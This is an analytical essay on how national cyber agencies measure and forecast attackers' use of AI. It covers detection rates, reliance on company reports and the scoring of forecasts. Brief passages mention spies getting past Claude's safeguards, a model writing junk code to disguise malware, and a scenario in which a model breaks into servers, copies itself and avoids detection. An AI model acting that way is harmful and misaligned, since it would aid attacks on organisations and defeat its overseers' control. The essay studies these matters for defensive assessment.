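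Suspects who confess can explain things that records don't show, such as why they turned to AI. In May 2024, police in Tokyo arrested a 25-year-old man who, according to Japanese news reports, admitted using chatbots to create ransomware although he had no technical training. His admission is direct evidence of uplift for a novice, which server counts can't provide. But suspects have reasons to exaggerate or play down their skill, so police would need to check what they say against what is on their computers. Arrests also tend to come long after the attack, and hackers who work for a foreign state are rarely arrested.

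### Which cases come to light

All these methods find some kinds of AI use much more easily than others. Closed commercial models are over-represented in public cases because their providers can investigate the logs, while AI use by a group that runs an open-weight model privately is nearly impossible to detect unless the group makes a mistake. Companies also choose which cases to publish for their own reasons.

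Operations against many targets are discovered first, because an attacker who tries hundreds of organisations will eventually hit one with good monitoring, or a decoy. An attacker who spends months on a single ministry may never do so. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security forecasts that AI-enabled activity will "likely" become harder to detect, which means a 60–74% chance on its scale. If it is right, known cases could become rarer even as the total number grows. The forecast would also be hard to confirm, because the cases that would support it would go undetected.

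Missed cases can make AI use look much rarer than it is. Suppose a country has 1,000 intrusions in a year and attackers use AI in 400 of them. If investigators recognise AI in one in five of those 400 cases and never report it in the other 600, they will count 80 cases, or 8% of intrusions, when the true share is 40%.

Dividing 8% by the detection rate recovers the true share, but in practice nobody knows the rate, and the answer depends heavily on it:

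| Assumed detection rate | Implied share of intrusions with AI |
|---|---|
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 40% | 20% |

False alarms complicate this further. If investigators also wrongly see AI in 5% of the 600 other intrusions, they add 30 cases and report 110, or 11%. More than a quarter of the reported cases are then mistakes. The correction becomes:

True share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

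Here that is (11% − 5%) ÷ (20% − 5%), or 40%.

The reported share can even fall when the true share rises. Suppose that the next year attackers use AI in 600 of 1,000 intrusions, but investigators now recognise only one in ten of those cases and raise no false alarms, so they report 60. The reported share falls from 8% to 6%, although the true share has risen from 40% to 60%.

The same overall detection rate can also hide a bias between types of model. Suppose half of the original 400 cases involve closed commercial models and half involve open-weight models that attackers run privately. If investigators recognise 35% of the first group and 5% of the second, they find 70 and 10 cases, still one in five overall. Closed models then account for 88% of the known cases but only half of all cases. A minister looking at the known cases might conclude that stricter rules for a few AI companies would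 solve nearly the whole problem.

Singapore's phishing figures have the same weakness. Detection software found signs of AI in five of the 40 emails from 2023. If the software caught only a fifth of AI-written emails and raised no false alarms, more than 60% of the 40 were written with AI. If it wrongly flagged one in eight human-written emails, all five could have been written by people.

### What incident reports could ask

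Agencies could reduce this uncertainty by asking victims and their investigators about the evidence for AI use. A form that asked only "Was AI used?" would mostly collect guesses, and agencies couldn't tell whether a company that answered "no" had searched carefully or never looked.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Did anyone look for signs of AI use? | No; yes, and found none; yes, and found some |
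| What was the evidence? | Provider's logs, malware that calls a model, traces in code, speed, a known attack server, the attacker's machine, a confession |
| In which stages of the attack did it appear? | Reconnaissance, entry, movement inside the network, theft or damage |
| Which model or framework was it, and how does the investigator know? | Name and source, or unknown |
| How confident is the investigator? | High, moderate or low |

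The first question matters most because an agency learns from the answer how many incidents anyone examined. The agency could then ask specialists to re-examine a random sample. If the original investigators had found AI in 8 of 100 incidents and the specialists confirmed those and found 12 more, the first group's detection rate would be at most 40%, and lower if the specialists had also missed some.

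Standard labels would make it easier to combine reports from different countries. MITRE's catalogues include entries such as "Generate Malicious Commands" and "Deploy AI Agent", which Google used in its May 2026 report. MITRE also lists LAMEHUG and PROMPTSTEAL as one piece of malware, which prevents double counting. The labels describe what attackers did but not how anyone knows they did it, so the form would still need its question about evidence.

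Victims would need a way to correct their answers later. A company that reports an intrusion within days may not learn that AI was used until months afterwards, when a provider closes an account or the police seize a computer. If agencies published both the first count and the revised one, readers could see how many cases the first had missed.

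## How much do the assessments rest on company reports?

Companies hold most of the evidence of AI use in attacks, because they run the models or protect the victims. An agency with no evidence of its own has to rely on what companies report. The AI section of ENISA's 2025 report has 34 footnotes, and 30 of them lead to a company's website. The UK's NCSC cites no individual sources for its forecasts, so outsiders can't make the same count for them.

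### What the agencies disclose about their sources

The NCSC lists the kinds of sources it uses, from classified intelligence to open sources, but doesn't say which ones any judgment rests on. All the links in its May 2025 assessment lead to its own website. Its claim that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation has "shrunk to days" may be based on the five-day average that Mandiant, a Google subsidiary, calculated for 2023, or on the NCSC's own secret data.

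The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security footnotes its assessments, but it also uses classified reporting, so the footnotes can't be the whole basis for its judgments. For example, it judges that foreign intelligence services are "very likely" using AI to find patterns in bulk data. It supports this with a book on AI and military power, a newsletter item about two companies in the United Arab Emirates, and the annual report of Palantir, an American software company. The newsletter item and the annual report are good evidence that such software is for sale, but weak evidence that a hostile service uses it. The analysts either had secret evidence or inferred that services use these tools because they are available.

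The only chart in the Canadian passage on AI also comes from public reports. It shows 107 generative AI incidents worldwide in 2023 that caused harm or nearly did, and a projected 138 in 2024, based on the first six months. The incidents aren't limited to cyber attacks, so the chart can't show whether AI-assisted intrusions increased.

*ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) draws mainly on open sources, along with anonymised information from EU members and partner companies. It uses probability words to separate ENISA's own assessments from what others reported. ENISA also warns that more reporting on a threat may reflect the audience's interest rather than more attacks. This applies especially to AI, because a security company gets more attention for reporting on AI than for reporting another stolen password.

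France's agency, ANSSI, separates its own observations from other people's most clearly. For most of the cases it did not observe itself, *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026) uses a French verb form that means "reportedly". ANSSI writes that it knows of no AI-assisted attack on a French organisation, but also that during its investigations it repeatedly saw websites that appeared to be AI-generated and that attackers used to host malware or profile visitors. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a website that delivers malware is part of an attack. ANSSI may not have linked the sites to French victims, or may not have been sure that AI had made them.

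### Who published the cited sources?

The table sorts references from three official documents by publisher, counting each cited work once per note. The Canadian column covers notes 138 to 143 in the French edition of the 2024 assessment, which concern online influence campaigns and bulk data analysis. The ENISA column covers every note in the AI section of the revised 2025 report, classified by web address. The ANSSI column covers the first 18 references, which support most of its section on how attackers use AI.

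| Publisher | Canada, 2024 | ENISA, 2025 | ANSSI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory or large technology company | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Security vendor | 0 | 23 | 7 |
| Other company | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Government or police | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Academic or think tank | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Press | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **28** | **34** | **18** |

Companies published 88% of the references in the ENISA section, 67% of those in the French sample and 14% of those in the Canadian one. The Canadian share cannot be compared with the others, because journalists investigate propaganda campaigns far more often than network intrusions. The Canadian references on deepfakes and phishing emails are more varied and include a notice from US agencies, three press articles, a blog post by the security company Palo Alto Networks and a paper in the journal *Scientific Reports*.

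Three of the five government sources in the Canadian sample are the Cyber Centre's own publications. An agency may cite itself to save space, but the reader then has to open another document to find the evidence.

Sorting by publisher can also hide where a claim came from. ANSSI cites both Google's report and an article in the technology news site The Register for the number of state groups that had used Google's Gemini model. The table counts the article as press, but the figures are Google's. Another press article that ANSSI cites, on the analysis of stolen data, reports a claim from Ukraine's cyber defence authorities rather than a company. ENISA's single academic reference is a preprint whose authors mostly worked at Google.

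ENISA cites many more sources from security vendors, which sell protection against attacks, than from AI laboratories. But the few laboratory reports support some of its most important claims. For example, ENISA cites only Google and OpenAI for its statement that groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea used AI for research and reconnaissance.

ENISA says on its *Cyber Threats* web page that it aims to make the report "industry and vendor agnostic". That is fair if it means favouring no single company. The report's 26 references to security vendors and other companies are spread across 21 firms, with no more than three for any one firm. But all vendors benefit if customers worry more about attacks, so using many of them doesn't remove the bias this creates.

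Some claims also have only one weak source. Boutemeur and colleagues assess that the appearance of a criminal AI system called Xanthorox "likely indicates" a move towards customised tools running on private servers. For this they cite a page by Destination Certification, a company that prepares people for security exams.

### Agencies that cite the same reports

ENISA and ANSSI use at least three of the same company reports on attackers' use of AI, from Google, Proofpoint and Trend Micro. ENISA and Canada cite the same CNN article about the deepfake video call in Hong Kong. Agreement between these agencies is therefore weaker evidence than if each had investigated separately.

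Agreement between agencies is weaker evidence when they all rely on the same company's report. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source is four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One such source raises the probability to 80%. Three such sources, reporting independently, raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to one, which is over 98%. If three agencies repeat one company's report without checking it, the probability is still 80%.

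Agencies also cite one another. ANSSI writes that AI could plausibly improve attacks significantly, particularly against poorly secured systems, and cites the NCSC's May 2025 assessment, which cites no sources of its own. The NCSC's judgment may rest partly on the "industry knowledge" it mentions, so a claim that two governments seem to support could have come from a company.

### How 80% of phishing emails became 80% of social engineering

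ENISA's best-known figure on AI comes from KnowBe4, a company that sells anti-phishing training and email security. Boutemeur and colleagues write in the report's summary that phishing campaigns using AI "reportedly" made up over 80% of social engineering seen worldwide. In the body, they make the narrower claim that AI had been used "to some extent" in over 80% of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025, and they cite KnowBe4's report in a footnote.

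The summary therefore extends a figure about emails to all social engineering, which also includes phone calls, text messages and fake verification pages. It also turns a share of emails into a share of campaigns. Suppose 20 campaigns use AI and send 4,000 emails each, while 80 campaigns without AI send 250 each. AI is then involved in 80% of the emails but only 20% of the campaigns.

"To some extent" is vague as well, since it could cover an email in which AI corrected one sentence. Singapore's agency found signs of AI in only 12% of the phishing emails it sampled from 2024. The two samples may have been very different, but a gap this wide suggests the result depends heavily on what counts as AI use and how the analysts look for it.

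ENISA did write "reportedly" both times, so careful readers can tell that the figure isn't its own. In the summary of its next Threat Landscape, published in September 2026, ENISA (2026) describes the "continued integration" of AI into malicious activity but gives no percentage for it.

### How Canada's bulletin used Microsoft's account of Storm-0940

Canada's October 2026 bulletin on agentic AI relies on a campaign that Microsoft had disclosed that week. The name of the group behind it also comes from Microsoft, which gives temporary names beginning with "Storm" to groups it has not fully identified. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security doesn't name Microsoft in its main account of the campaign. It footnotes its description of the framework and its claim that some attacks took under three hours.

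The Cyber Centre doesn't say in this account that it saw the group in Canadian networks or examined any of Microsoft's data. It contributes its own interpretation, calling the reusable framework more important than the group behind it. It uses "we assess" when forecasting that such activity will become harder to detect, and says the disclosure gives its earlier warnings about AI "new urgency". The agency uses a company's report to support its own forecasts, which is reasonable if the report is accurate.

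Microsoft and Canada's Cyber Centre both give the three-hour figure, but that doesn't mean both measured it. The Cyber Centre may have checked the figure privately, though its bulletin gives no sign of that. The Cyber Centre's advisory a month later was more independent, because it included the agency's own count of servers running ARTEX and similar tools.

New Zealand's NCSC relied even more directly on a company when it repeated Anthropic's announcement about its Mythos model. Epoch AI later judged the model's practical gain in finding flaws to be unclear.

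### ENISA's faulty references

Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, found many faulty references in two reports that ENISA published in October and November 2025. According to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which cites Der Spiegel, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were wrong, and there were strong signs that an AI model had invented sources. One faulty web address, supposedly for a Microsoft blog post, contained the name APT29, although Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard.

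An error rate of 26 in 492 is about 5%. If the errors had been spread evenly through the Threat Landscape, about two of the 34 notes on AI would have been wrong. A wrong address means that nobody clicked on the link before publication, but it doesn't make the claim false, because the analyst may have read a real article and then used AI to format the references.

ENISA later corrected some of the links in a revised version, according to *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security. The 2026 edition opens with a new disclaimer in which ENISA says that it made only limited use of AI to collect and process data, that experts checked the results, and that all references worked at the time of publication.

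ANSSI's reference list also contains a mistake. Where it should name the author of a Proofpoint article, it gives what looks like the file name of a report on FraudGPT, a criminal chatbot. The link points to Proofpoint, so the mistake is harmless, and ordinary reference software could have caused it.

### What the AI and technology companies publish

Regular company reporting on state hackers' use of chatbots began in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI described the same five state-linked groups. Microsoft knew the groups from tracking their attacks, and OpenAI could see what the groups' accounts had asked its models. Microsoft said the two companies had found no significant attacks using the models they monitored. Their evidence was complementary, but Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, so neither company could independently check the other.

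OpenAI later published a series of reports on accounts it had closed, and in October 2025 it counted more than 40 networks since the series began. That total includes propaganda and fraud, so it isn't a count of hacking groups. Anthropic has published fewer cases but described some at length, including the extortion and espionage campaigns of 2025.

Google can combine Gemini's account records with what Mandiant learns from investigating break-ins. In January 2025 it reported that at least ten groups linked to Iran, twenty linked to China, nine linked to North Korea and three linked to Russia had used Gemini. A group that only translated documents counts the same as one that wrote malware, so these figures don't measure harm. The Russian number could be low because Russian hackers used less AI or because they preferred other models.

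Microsoft sees the most activity outside chatbots. Tech Edition (2025) reports that the company processes more than 100 trillion security signals a day and screens five billion emails. A signal may be as minor as a log-in, so the total doesn't show how many attacks Microsoft detects or how many involve AI.

| Company | What it can see | What it publishes | What outsiders usually can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
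| OpenAI | Use of ChatGPT and its other services | Short cases about closed accounts | What happened to victims, and how many abusers it missed |
| Anthropic | Use of Claude, including commands run through Claude Code | A few detailed cases | Victims' names, full logs and most technical traces |
| Google | Use of Gemini, and break-ins that Mandiant investigates | Named groups, malware families and trends | How often attackers use AI overall |
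| Microsoft | Log-ins, email and activity on customers' systems | Profiles of groups and an annual report | The data behind its totals |

Each of the four chooses cases from the attacks it can see and is more likely to publish those that are new or dramatic, so the published cases aren't a random sample. Ten published cases are good evidence that attackers do something, but they can't show whether 1% or 50% of attackers do it.

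### Commercial interest and missing evidence

AI companies can benefit from warnings about their own products, because helping spies makes a model seem powerful. *IA et cybersécurité*, from France's advisory council on AI (the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique), discusses companies' claims about how dangerous their models are in the context of marketing and fundraising, and notes that OpenAI's March 2026 funding round raised $122 billion. Security vendors benefit more directly, because they sell protection against the attacks they describe.

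Critics of Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report questioned both the company's motives and its evidence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. Meta was a competitor that released such models, so LeCun had an interest too. Security researchers objected, more usefully, that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or digital fingerprints of their files.

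Defenders use such indicators to search their own records. If a bank finds one of the published addresses in last September's logs, it has discovered a possible intrusion and confirmed part of the report. Without indicators, readers had to trust Anthropic about the attackers, the victims and how much of the work AI had done. Some experienced hackers also doubted that the attackers could have got so much useful work out of a model that often frustrated legitimate users.

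Anthropic also had to correct its report. It first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then changed this to thousands in total, often several per second. The original speed was implausible, and an outside reviewer might have caught the error before publication. The correction didn't affect the main claim that Claude had carried out most of the campaign.

Research published under a university's name can have the same problems. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security published a working paper claiming that AI was behind about 80% of the ransomware attacks they had examined. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the paper listed nearly every major ransomware group as using AI, without giving evidence. It also listed Emotet, an older malware operation that had long been inactive. MIT removed the paper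 in November 2025 and said the researchers were updating it. An agency that had cited the paper would have appeared to rely on academic research when the claim came partly from a company.

Security companies can also mistake researchers' prototypes for real attacks. In August 2025, ESET announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware, but it turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. ANSSI cites ESET's announcement but describes PromptLock as a university project, so its analysts did not simply repeat the company's initial claim.

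Circular citation makes weak claims look stronger. In their report for the EU agency ENISA, Boutemeur and colleagues cite the security company Socket three times, including for "slopsquatting", in which attackers publish malicious software under package names that AI models have made up. Socket then covered the report in a blog post by Gooding, *ENISA's 2025 Threat Landscape*, which presents AI as a central theme of the report and mentions the large share of phishing that used AI. The phishing claim came from KnowBe4, not Socket. But customers reading Socket's blog could still see an EU agency's warning that rested partly on evidence from Socket.

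### In defence of company reports

Companies often have the only records that can show whether attackers used AI. ANSSI accepts that it is difficult to judge attackers' progress just from how they interact with their targets. Companies' commercial interest is a reason to ask for more evidence, but not to assume that their reports are false. If agencies had ignored those reports, they would have missed the 2025 espionage campaign or learned about it much later.

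Some disclosures also embarrass the company, which makes them more credible than claims that only flatter it. Anthropic, for example, admitted that spies had got past Claude's safeguards and that some of Claude's results were wrong. But its overall message that Claude could do most of the work in an espionage campaign still advertised Claude's abilities.

Companies also have legitimate reasons to withhold indicators. Publishing a server's address alerts the attackers, who can then stop using it, and logs may identify victims who have not told their customers about the attack. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. A company could answer much of the criticism by giving the full evidence to an agency and letting the agency publish what it could confirm.

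Agencies may already have such confirmation, even if their public footnotes don't cite it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security writes that Chinese state hackers compromised at least 20 federal networks over four years, so it clearly has direct evidence about serious intrusions. It may also have intercepted messages in which attackers discuss AI.

However, secret evidence isn't necessarily independent of company reports. If a company shares its findings privately before publishing them, an analyst could receive the same information twice, in a confidential briefing and in a public report. ANSSI said it knew of no AI-assisted attack in France, which suggests that at least one agency wasn't relying on secret domestic cases when it described the threat. An agency could help readers without revealing its sources by marking each claim as "reported by a company", "confirmed by us" or "observed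 by us".

### What official access to models can check

Governments can test AI models themselves instead of relying on companies' descriptions of them. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and OpenAI's Astra models in November, and the NCSC based its December warning on the Astra results. In the United States, a government testing centre has had agreements since August 2024 that give it access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

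Project Glasswing provides a different kind of check because browser developers who received Mythos Preview can tell whether a reported flaw is real, unlike outsiders who have only read Anthropic's announcement. But Anthropic chose the participants, and most independent researchers could not repeat the work.

Official testing also depends on the companies' cooperation. The British institute was able to run OpenAI's models without their usual safeguards; otherwise, the models would have refused some of the tasks in its test. A company that dislikes its results could be slower to offer its next model for testing, so testers may hesitate to criticise the company. Laws that guaranteed access would reduce this pressure.

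Even officials with full access to a model would need the provider's account logs and the victims' records to find out who has misused it.

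## Which agencies and which judgments score best?

The agencies can't yet be ranked because only the UK's NCSC has made enough forecasts about AI whose deadlines have passed. Six of its forecasts from January 2024 can be scored under lenient rules. Their average Brier score is 0.06, far better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. None can be scored under the strict rules because the necessary evidence isn't public.

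ISMS.online, a company that sells compliance software, wrote that "many of the NCSC's predictions" from 2024 had come true, but it didn't check them one by one.

### The scorecard

The table uses the lenient rules and the middle of each probability range. A forecast counts as risky if ordinary developments could plausibly have proved it wrong by its deadline. "Provisional" means the predicted event has been seen but the forecast period may still be running. The averages exclude provisional scores because events can confirm a forecast early but rarely refute one early.

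| Agency and date | Judgment | Range | Deadline | Outcome | Brier score | Risky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024 | AI "almost certainly" improves phishing and reconnaissance | 95–100% | January 2026 | Came true | 0.0006 | No |
| NCSC, January 2024 | AI "likely" to help find flaws and write exploits | 55–75% | January 2026 | Came true | 0.12 | Yes |
| NCSC, January 2024 | "Almost certain" that capable groups will sell AI tools | 95–100% | January 2026 | Came true | 0.0006 | No |
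| NCSC, January 2024 | More advanced uses "unlikely" before 2025 | 25–35% | End of 2024 | Did not happen | 0.09 | Yes |
| NCSC, January 2024 | Sophisticated uses "highly likely" to stay with well-resourced attackers | 80–90% | January 2026 | Came true, debatable | 0.02 | Yes |
| NCSC, January 2024 | AI will "likely" contribute to ransomware | 55–75% | January 2026 | Came true | 0.12 | No |
| NCSC, January 2024 | AI will "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks | 95–100% | January 2026 | Cannot be determined | – | Yes |
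| NCSC, May 2025 | AI will "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known flaws | 95–100% | "By 2027" | Came true, provisional | 0.0006 | No |
| NCSC, May 2025 | AI will "highly likely" improve skilled attackers' use of zero-days | 80–90% | "To 2027" | Came true, provisional | 0.02 | Yes |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Skilled attackers "highly likely" to use AI automation for evasion and scale | 80–90% | "By 2027" | Came true, provisional | 0.02 | No |
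| NCSC, May 2025 | Biggest AI development "highly likely" to be in finding and exploiting flaws | 80–90% | To 2027 | Open | – | Yes |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" | 25–35% | "To 2027" | Open | – | Yes |
| NCSC, November 2026 | Ransomware attack on infrastructure with AI-powered malware "highly likely" | 80–90% | "By 2028" | Open | – | Yes |
| NCSC, November 2026 | Attackers "highly likely" to still need people | 80–90% | "To 2028" | Open | – | Yes |
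| BSI, April 2024 | Tool that breaks into arbitrary networks alone unlikely soon | No scale | None | Cannot be scored | – | No |
| CSA, 2024 | AI will "likely" make people more prone to fall for phishing | No scale | None | Cannot be determined | – | No |
| Cyber Centre, 2026 | Leading models will "likely" exceed industry expectations | 60–74% | None | Cannot be scored | – | No |
| Cyber Centre, October 2026 | AI-enabled attacks will "likely" become harder to detect | 60–74% | None | Cannot be scored | – | No |

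Finding flaws and writing exploits share a row because the NCSC put them in one sentence. The judgment on evasion and scale is easy to confirm. Storm-0940's campaign against hundreds of organisations is evidence of scale, and attackers evaded detection by having a model write junk code to disguise their malware.

One of the six key judgements in Canada's 2024 national assessment is a dated forecast. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote that ransomware gangs would "almost certainly" escalate their extortion tactics over the next two years. That period ended in autumn 2026, but the forecast isn't about AI, so scoring it wouldn't measure how well the agency understands AI.

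The NCSC's unresolved forecast on automated attacks could change its record more than any of its other 2025 forecasts. ISMS.online paraphrased it as "unlikely before 2027", which assumes the earlier of the two possible deadlines.

### Why the average misleads

Suppose an agency publishes ten "almost certain" statements, at 97.5% each, and all ten come true. It also calls one event "unlikely", at 30%, and that event happens. Its average is:

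(10 × 0.000625 + 0.49) ÷ 11 ≈ 0.045

The 0.045 makes the agency's record look excellent even if the one forecast it got wrong was an important one. The ten accurate statements might be that AI helps with phishing, translation and similar tasks, while the eleventh might be about an AI that takes over company networks by itself. The other ten would be of little help to a company that had planned its defences around the eleventh.

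The agency could improve its average further by publishing more easy statements. With 20 of them instead of ten, the same mistake would give it an average of about 0.024. This can happen unintentionally, because an agency that wants to cover its subject thoroughly will include many statements that nobody doubts.

The NCSC's real average has a different weakness, which is that it rests on only six forecasts. All six fell on the right side of 50%. If the agency's probabilities were exactly right and the forecasts were independent, all six would do so about 24% of the time. The record is therefore consistent with a well-calibrated agency, but also with one that was too cautious when it wrote "likely".

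### Would "more of everything" have done as well?

In January 2024, a forecaster who knew nothing about hacking could have given a 97.5% chance, on every question, that AI would help attackers more and that the help would spread to more of them. Four of the six scored forecasts are that AI will help attackers in some way. The other two are about limits on that help: advanced uses would not arrive before 2025, and sophisticated uses would stay with well-resourced groups.

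| Forecasts | NCSC's average | Rule's average |
|---|---|---|
| Four on AI helping attackers | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Two on limits to that help | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| All six | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| All six, if the 2025 extortion campaign counts as a sophisticated use | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The rule scores better than the NCSC on the first four because its forecasts are more confident, but much worse on the other two. The NCSC's whole advantage over a rule that uses no knowledge of the subject therefore comes from those two forecasts, which were about what AI would not do, or would not do for everyone.

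The NCSC's advantage over the rule depends on one debatable verdict, as the last row shows. If one criminal's extortion of 17 organisations counts as a sophisticated use of AI, the NCSC was wrong about who could use AI that way, and the rule scores slightly higher.

### Credit for forecasts that could have failed

The NCSC's best forecast may be one that hasn't been scored yet. In May 2025 the agency judged that the most significant AI development in cyber security would "highly likely" come from finding and exploiting software flaws. This could easily have been wrong, because deepfakes were getting most of the public attention and the agency had put social engineering first only 15 months earlier. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 11 months after the forecast, and software companies later issued patches at a record rate. The forecast has no score yet because someone could argue that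 AI agents that run whole attacks are the bigger development.

Another good judgment had no probability word. In January 2024 the NCSC wrote that the threat through 2025 would come from improvements to existing techniques. It repeated the idea in 2025, when it expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions without "creating novel threat vectors". Many people at the time feared entirely new kinds of attack. Constantin reports that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still relied on known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen passwords and social engineering. In the November 2026 speech that Martin reported, Richard Horne of the NCSC also blamed old weaknesses.

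This judgment warrants some caution because part of the evidence for it comes from the agency that made it. It also may not hold for much longer, since the models that solved Zero Energy did original research during the attack.

The forecast that advanced uses of AI were "unlikely" before 2025 also deserves some credit. An agency whose job is to warn people has little to gain from saying that something is unlikely to happen soon. It would have been blamed if the forecast had been wrong, and few people noticed that it was right.

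By contrast, the three forecasts with the best scores in the table, 0.0006 each, deserve the least credit. When the NCSC published them, attackers were already doing all three things it predicted, or close to it.

### How many forecasts can be compared across agencies?

No two agencies in the table forecast the same event for the same period at about the same time.

The two most similar judgments are about detection. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that teams of people and AI would "highly likely" make malicious activity harder to identify and track, unless defenders developed effective AI of their own. In October 2026 Canada's Cyber Centre judged that AI-enabled attacks would "likely" become harder to spot. "Highly likely" means about 85% on the NCSC's scale, and "likely" means about 67% on the Cyber Centre's. The 18-point gap could reflect the NCSC's condition, the 17 months between the judgments,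 or the lack of a deadline in the Canadian one.

The judgments in a second pair aren't independent, though they look better matched. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence*, an advisory on the most capable models, predicts that they "will likely exceed industry expectations". The Five Eyes agencies made nearly the same prediction in June 2026. Canada is one of the five, so the comparison is mostly between the Cyber Centre and itself.

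Germany's BSI and the NCSC gave somewhat different judgments about malicious code within three months of each other in 2024. Both could have been right, because the BSI was mostly describing the present and the NCSC was looking two years ahead.

A ranking that ignored these problems would favor the wrong agencies. The BSI, CSA and the Cyber Centre have no bad scores only because none of their judgments have been scored. The NCSC might look worse than all three by the end of 2027 simply because it gave dates. An agency that makes forecasts that can be proved wrong is more useful to readers than one that doesn't, even if some of those forecasts fail.

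### How quickly did the agencies change their minds?

The agencies can't be compared with one another on accuracy, so the table shows how long each one took to make its next relevant statement after new evidence contradicted what it had written or made it out of date.

| Evidence | Response | Delay | Did the agency say its view had changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agent exploits known flaws, April 2024 | NCSC puts software flaws first, May 2025 | About 13 months | No |
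| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Cyber Centre warns about finding and exploiting flaws, by June 2026 | Under three months | Partly |
| Microsoft discloses Storm-0940, October 2026 | Cyber Centre bulletin | Same week | No, it saw support for earlier warnings |
| Zero Energy tests, November 2026 | NCSC blog post, 1 December 2026 | Under three weeks | Partly |

The NCSC's formal assessments are the slowest. It published the second about 15 months after the first and the third about 18 months after the second. If open-weight models trail the leading models by four to six months, they could catch up with the previous frontier three or four times in 18 months.

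The NCSC also said little about its biggest change of mind. The May 2025 assessment "builds on" the one from January 2024, but the NCSC didn't review its earlier judgments or explain which no longer held. Readers have to compare the two documents to see that it now treated software flaws as the main concern instead of a minor one, and had dropped its assumption of no major breakthrough. It also didn't say whether new intelligence, public research or a rethink had caused the change.

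The NCSC did not explain how its lower probability for attacks without people in November 2026 relates to its earlier judgment, so readers cannot tell whether the agency had become more sceptical or was talking about something different.

The NCSC's December blog post was much faster and somewhat more open. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC told organisations that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is "now likely out of date". This advice is aimed at companies reviewing their own risks and doesn't retract the NCSC's own assessment of May 2025, but applying it consistently would mean treating that assessment's judgments as expired, whatever their stated deadline.

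Canada's Cyber Centre publishes short documents more often. The AI coverage in its October 2024 assessment dealt mostly with social engineering and the analysis of bulk data. In its January 2026 ransomware outlook, the centre warned that criminals were using AI tools to target victims more easily (CFJC Today, *Criminals using AI to commit ransomware attacks, cybersecurity centre warns*, 2026). By June it was warning that AI could find and exploit flaws much faster than before.

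The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had a good opportunity to react quickly because, according to its June statement (2026), it takes part in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos Preview. The statement puts the danger from software flaws first, then cites the 2024 assessment for the view that AI is "also" lowering barriers to entry. The agency's emphasis had therefore shifted since 2024.

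The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security comes closest to admitting surprise, in its advisory on frontier models. It writes that these models "have been shown to exceed the performance expectations" in cyber security, but doesn't say whose expectations. If its own analysts were among those surprised, saying so would help readers allow for similar surprises in its current judgments.

Faster judgments seem to be less precise. The 2025 assessment took longest and gave probabilities with dates. The blog post appeared on the day the test results became public and hedged with "possible – perhaps likely". An agency could be both fast and precise by keeping a public list of its open forecasts and changing the number for a forecast when the evidence changes. For example, on 1 December the NCSC could have raised or confirmed its figure for attacks carried out without people in one sentence, without a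 new assessment.

### How do other forecasters compare?

Experts outside the cyber agencies have also published dated views on AI, but few of them answer the same questions.

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest equivalent to an official assessment. A large group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio writes it with the backing of about 30 governments. Its first full edition, in January 2025, found that AI systems could handle cyber tasks of low and medium complexity, and that it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. The second, in February 2026, still left that question open. The NCSC was less cautious in December 2024, when it wrote that the gains for defence would exceed those for attack. The scientists mostly summarised existing research and gave no probabilities, so their report can't be scored either.

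Surveys of AI researchers do give probabilities, though mostly for AI in general. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and published the results in January 2024, the same month as the NCSC's first assessment. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A survey one year earlier had put this date at 2060. The forecast has little bearing on hacking, but it is a good example of open revision because Grace and colleagues reported the old date, the new date and the 13-year difference. The NCSC's second assessment lacks this kind of comparison.

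*AI 2027* came closest on timing. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published the scenario in April 2025, a month before the NCSC called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely. In the scenario, a model in January 2027 can plan and carry out a break-in at other companies' AI servers, copy itself there and avoid detection. The Hugging Face intrusion partly matched this in July 2026, six months before the scenario's date. The scenario was therefore closer than the NCSC's reasoning on what models would be able to do, and if anything its date was slightly late.

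This deserves limited weight for two reasons. The Hugging Face case doesn't show a model copying itself or staying hidden, so only part of the prediction came true. *AI 2027* is also a story with two alternative endings, and it gives no probability for this step. A story with hundreds of details will get some of them right, and readers tend to remember those.

Research institutes that extend past trends give numbers, but a trend can't predict a jump. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend that Epoch AI used, so someone who had extended that trend would have expected that level of skill at exploiting flaws in late 2026 instead of April. That is a much smaller error than expecting human experts to remain necessary throughout, and the trend gave a number that others could check.

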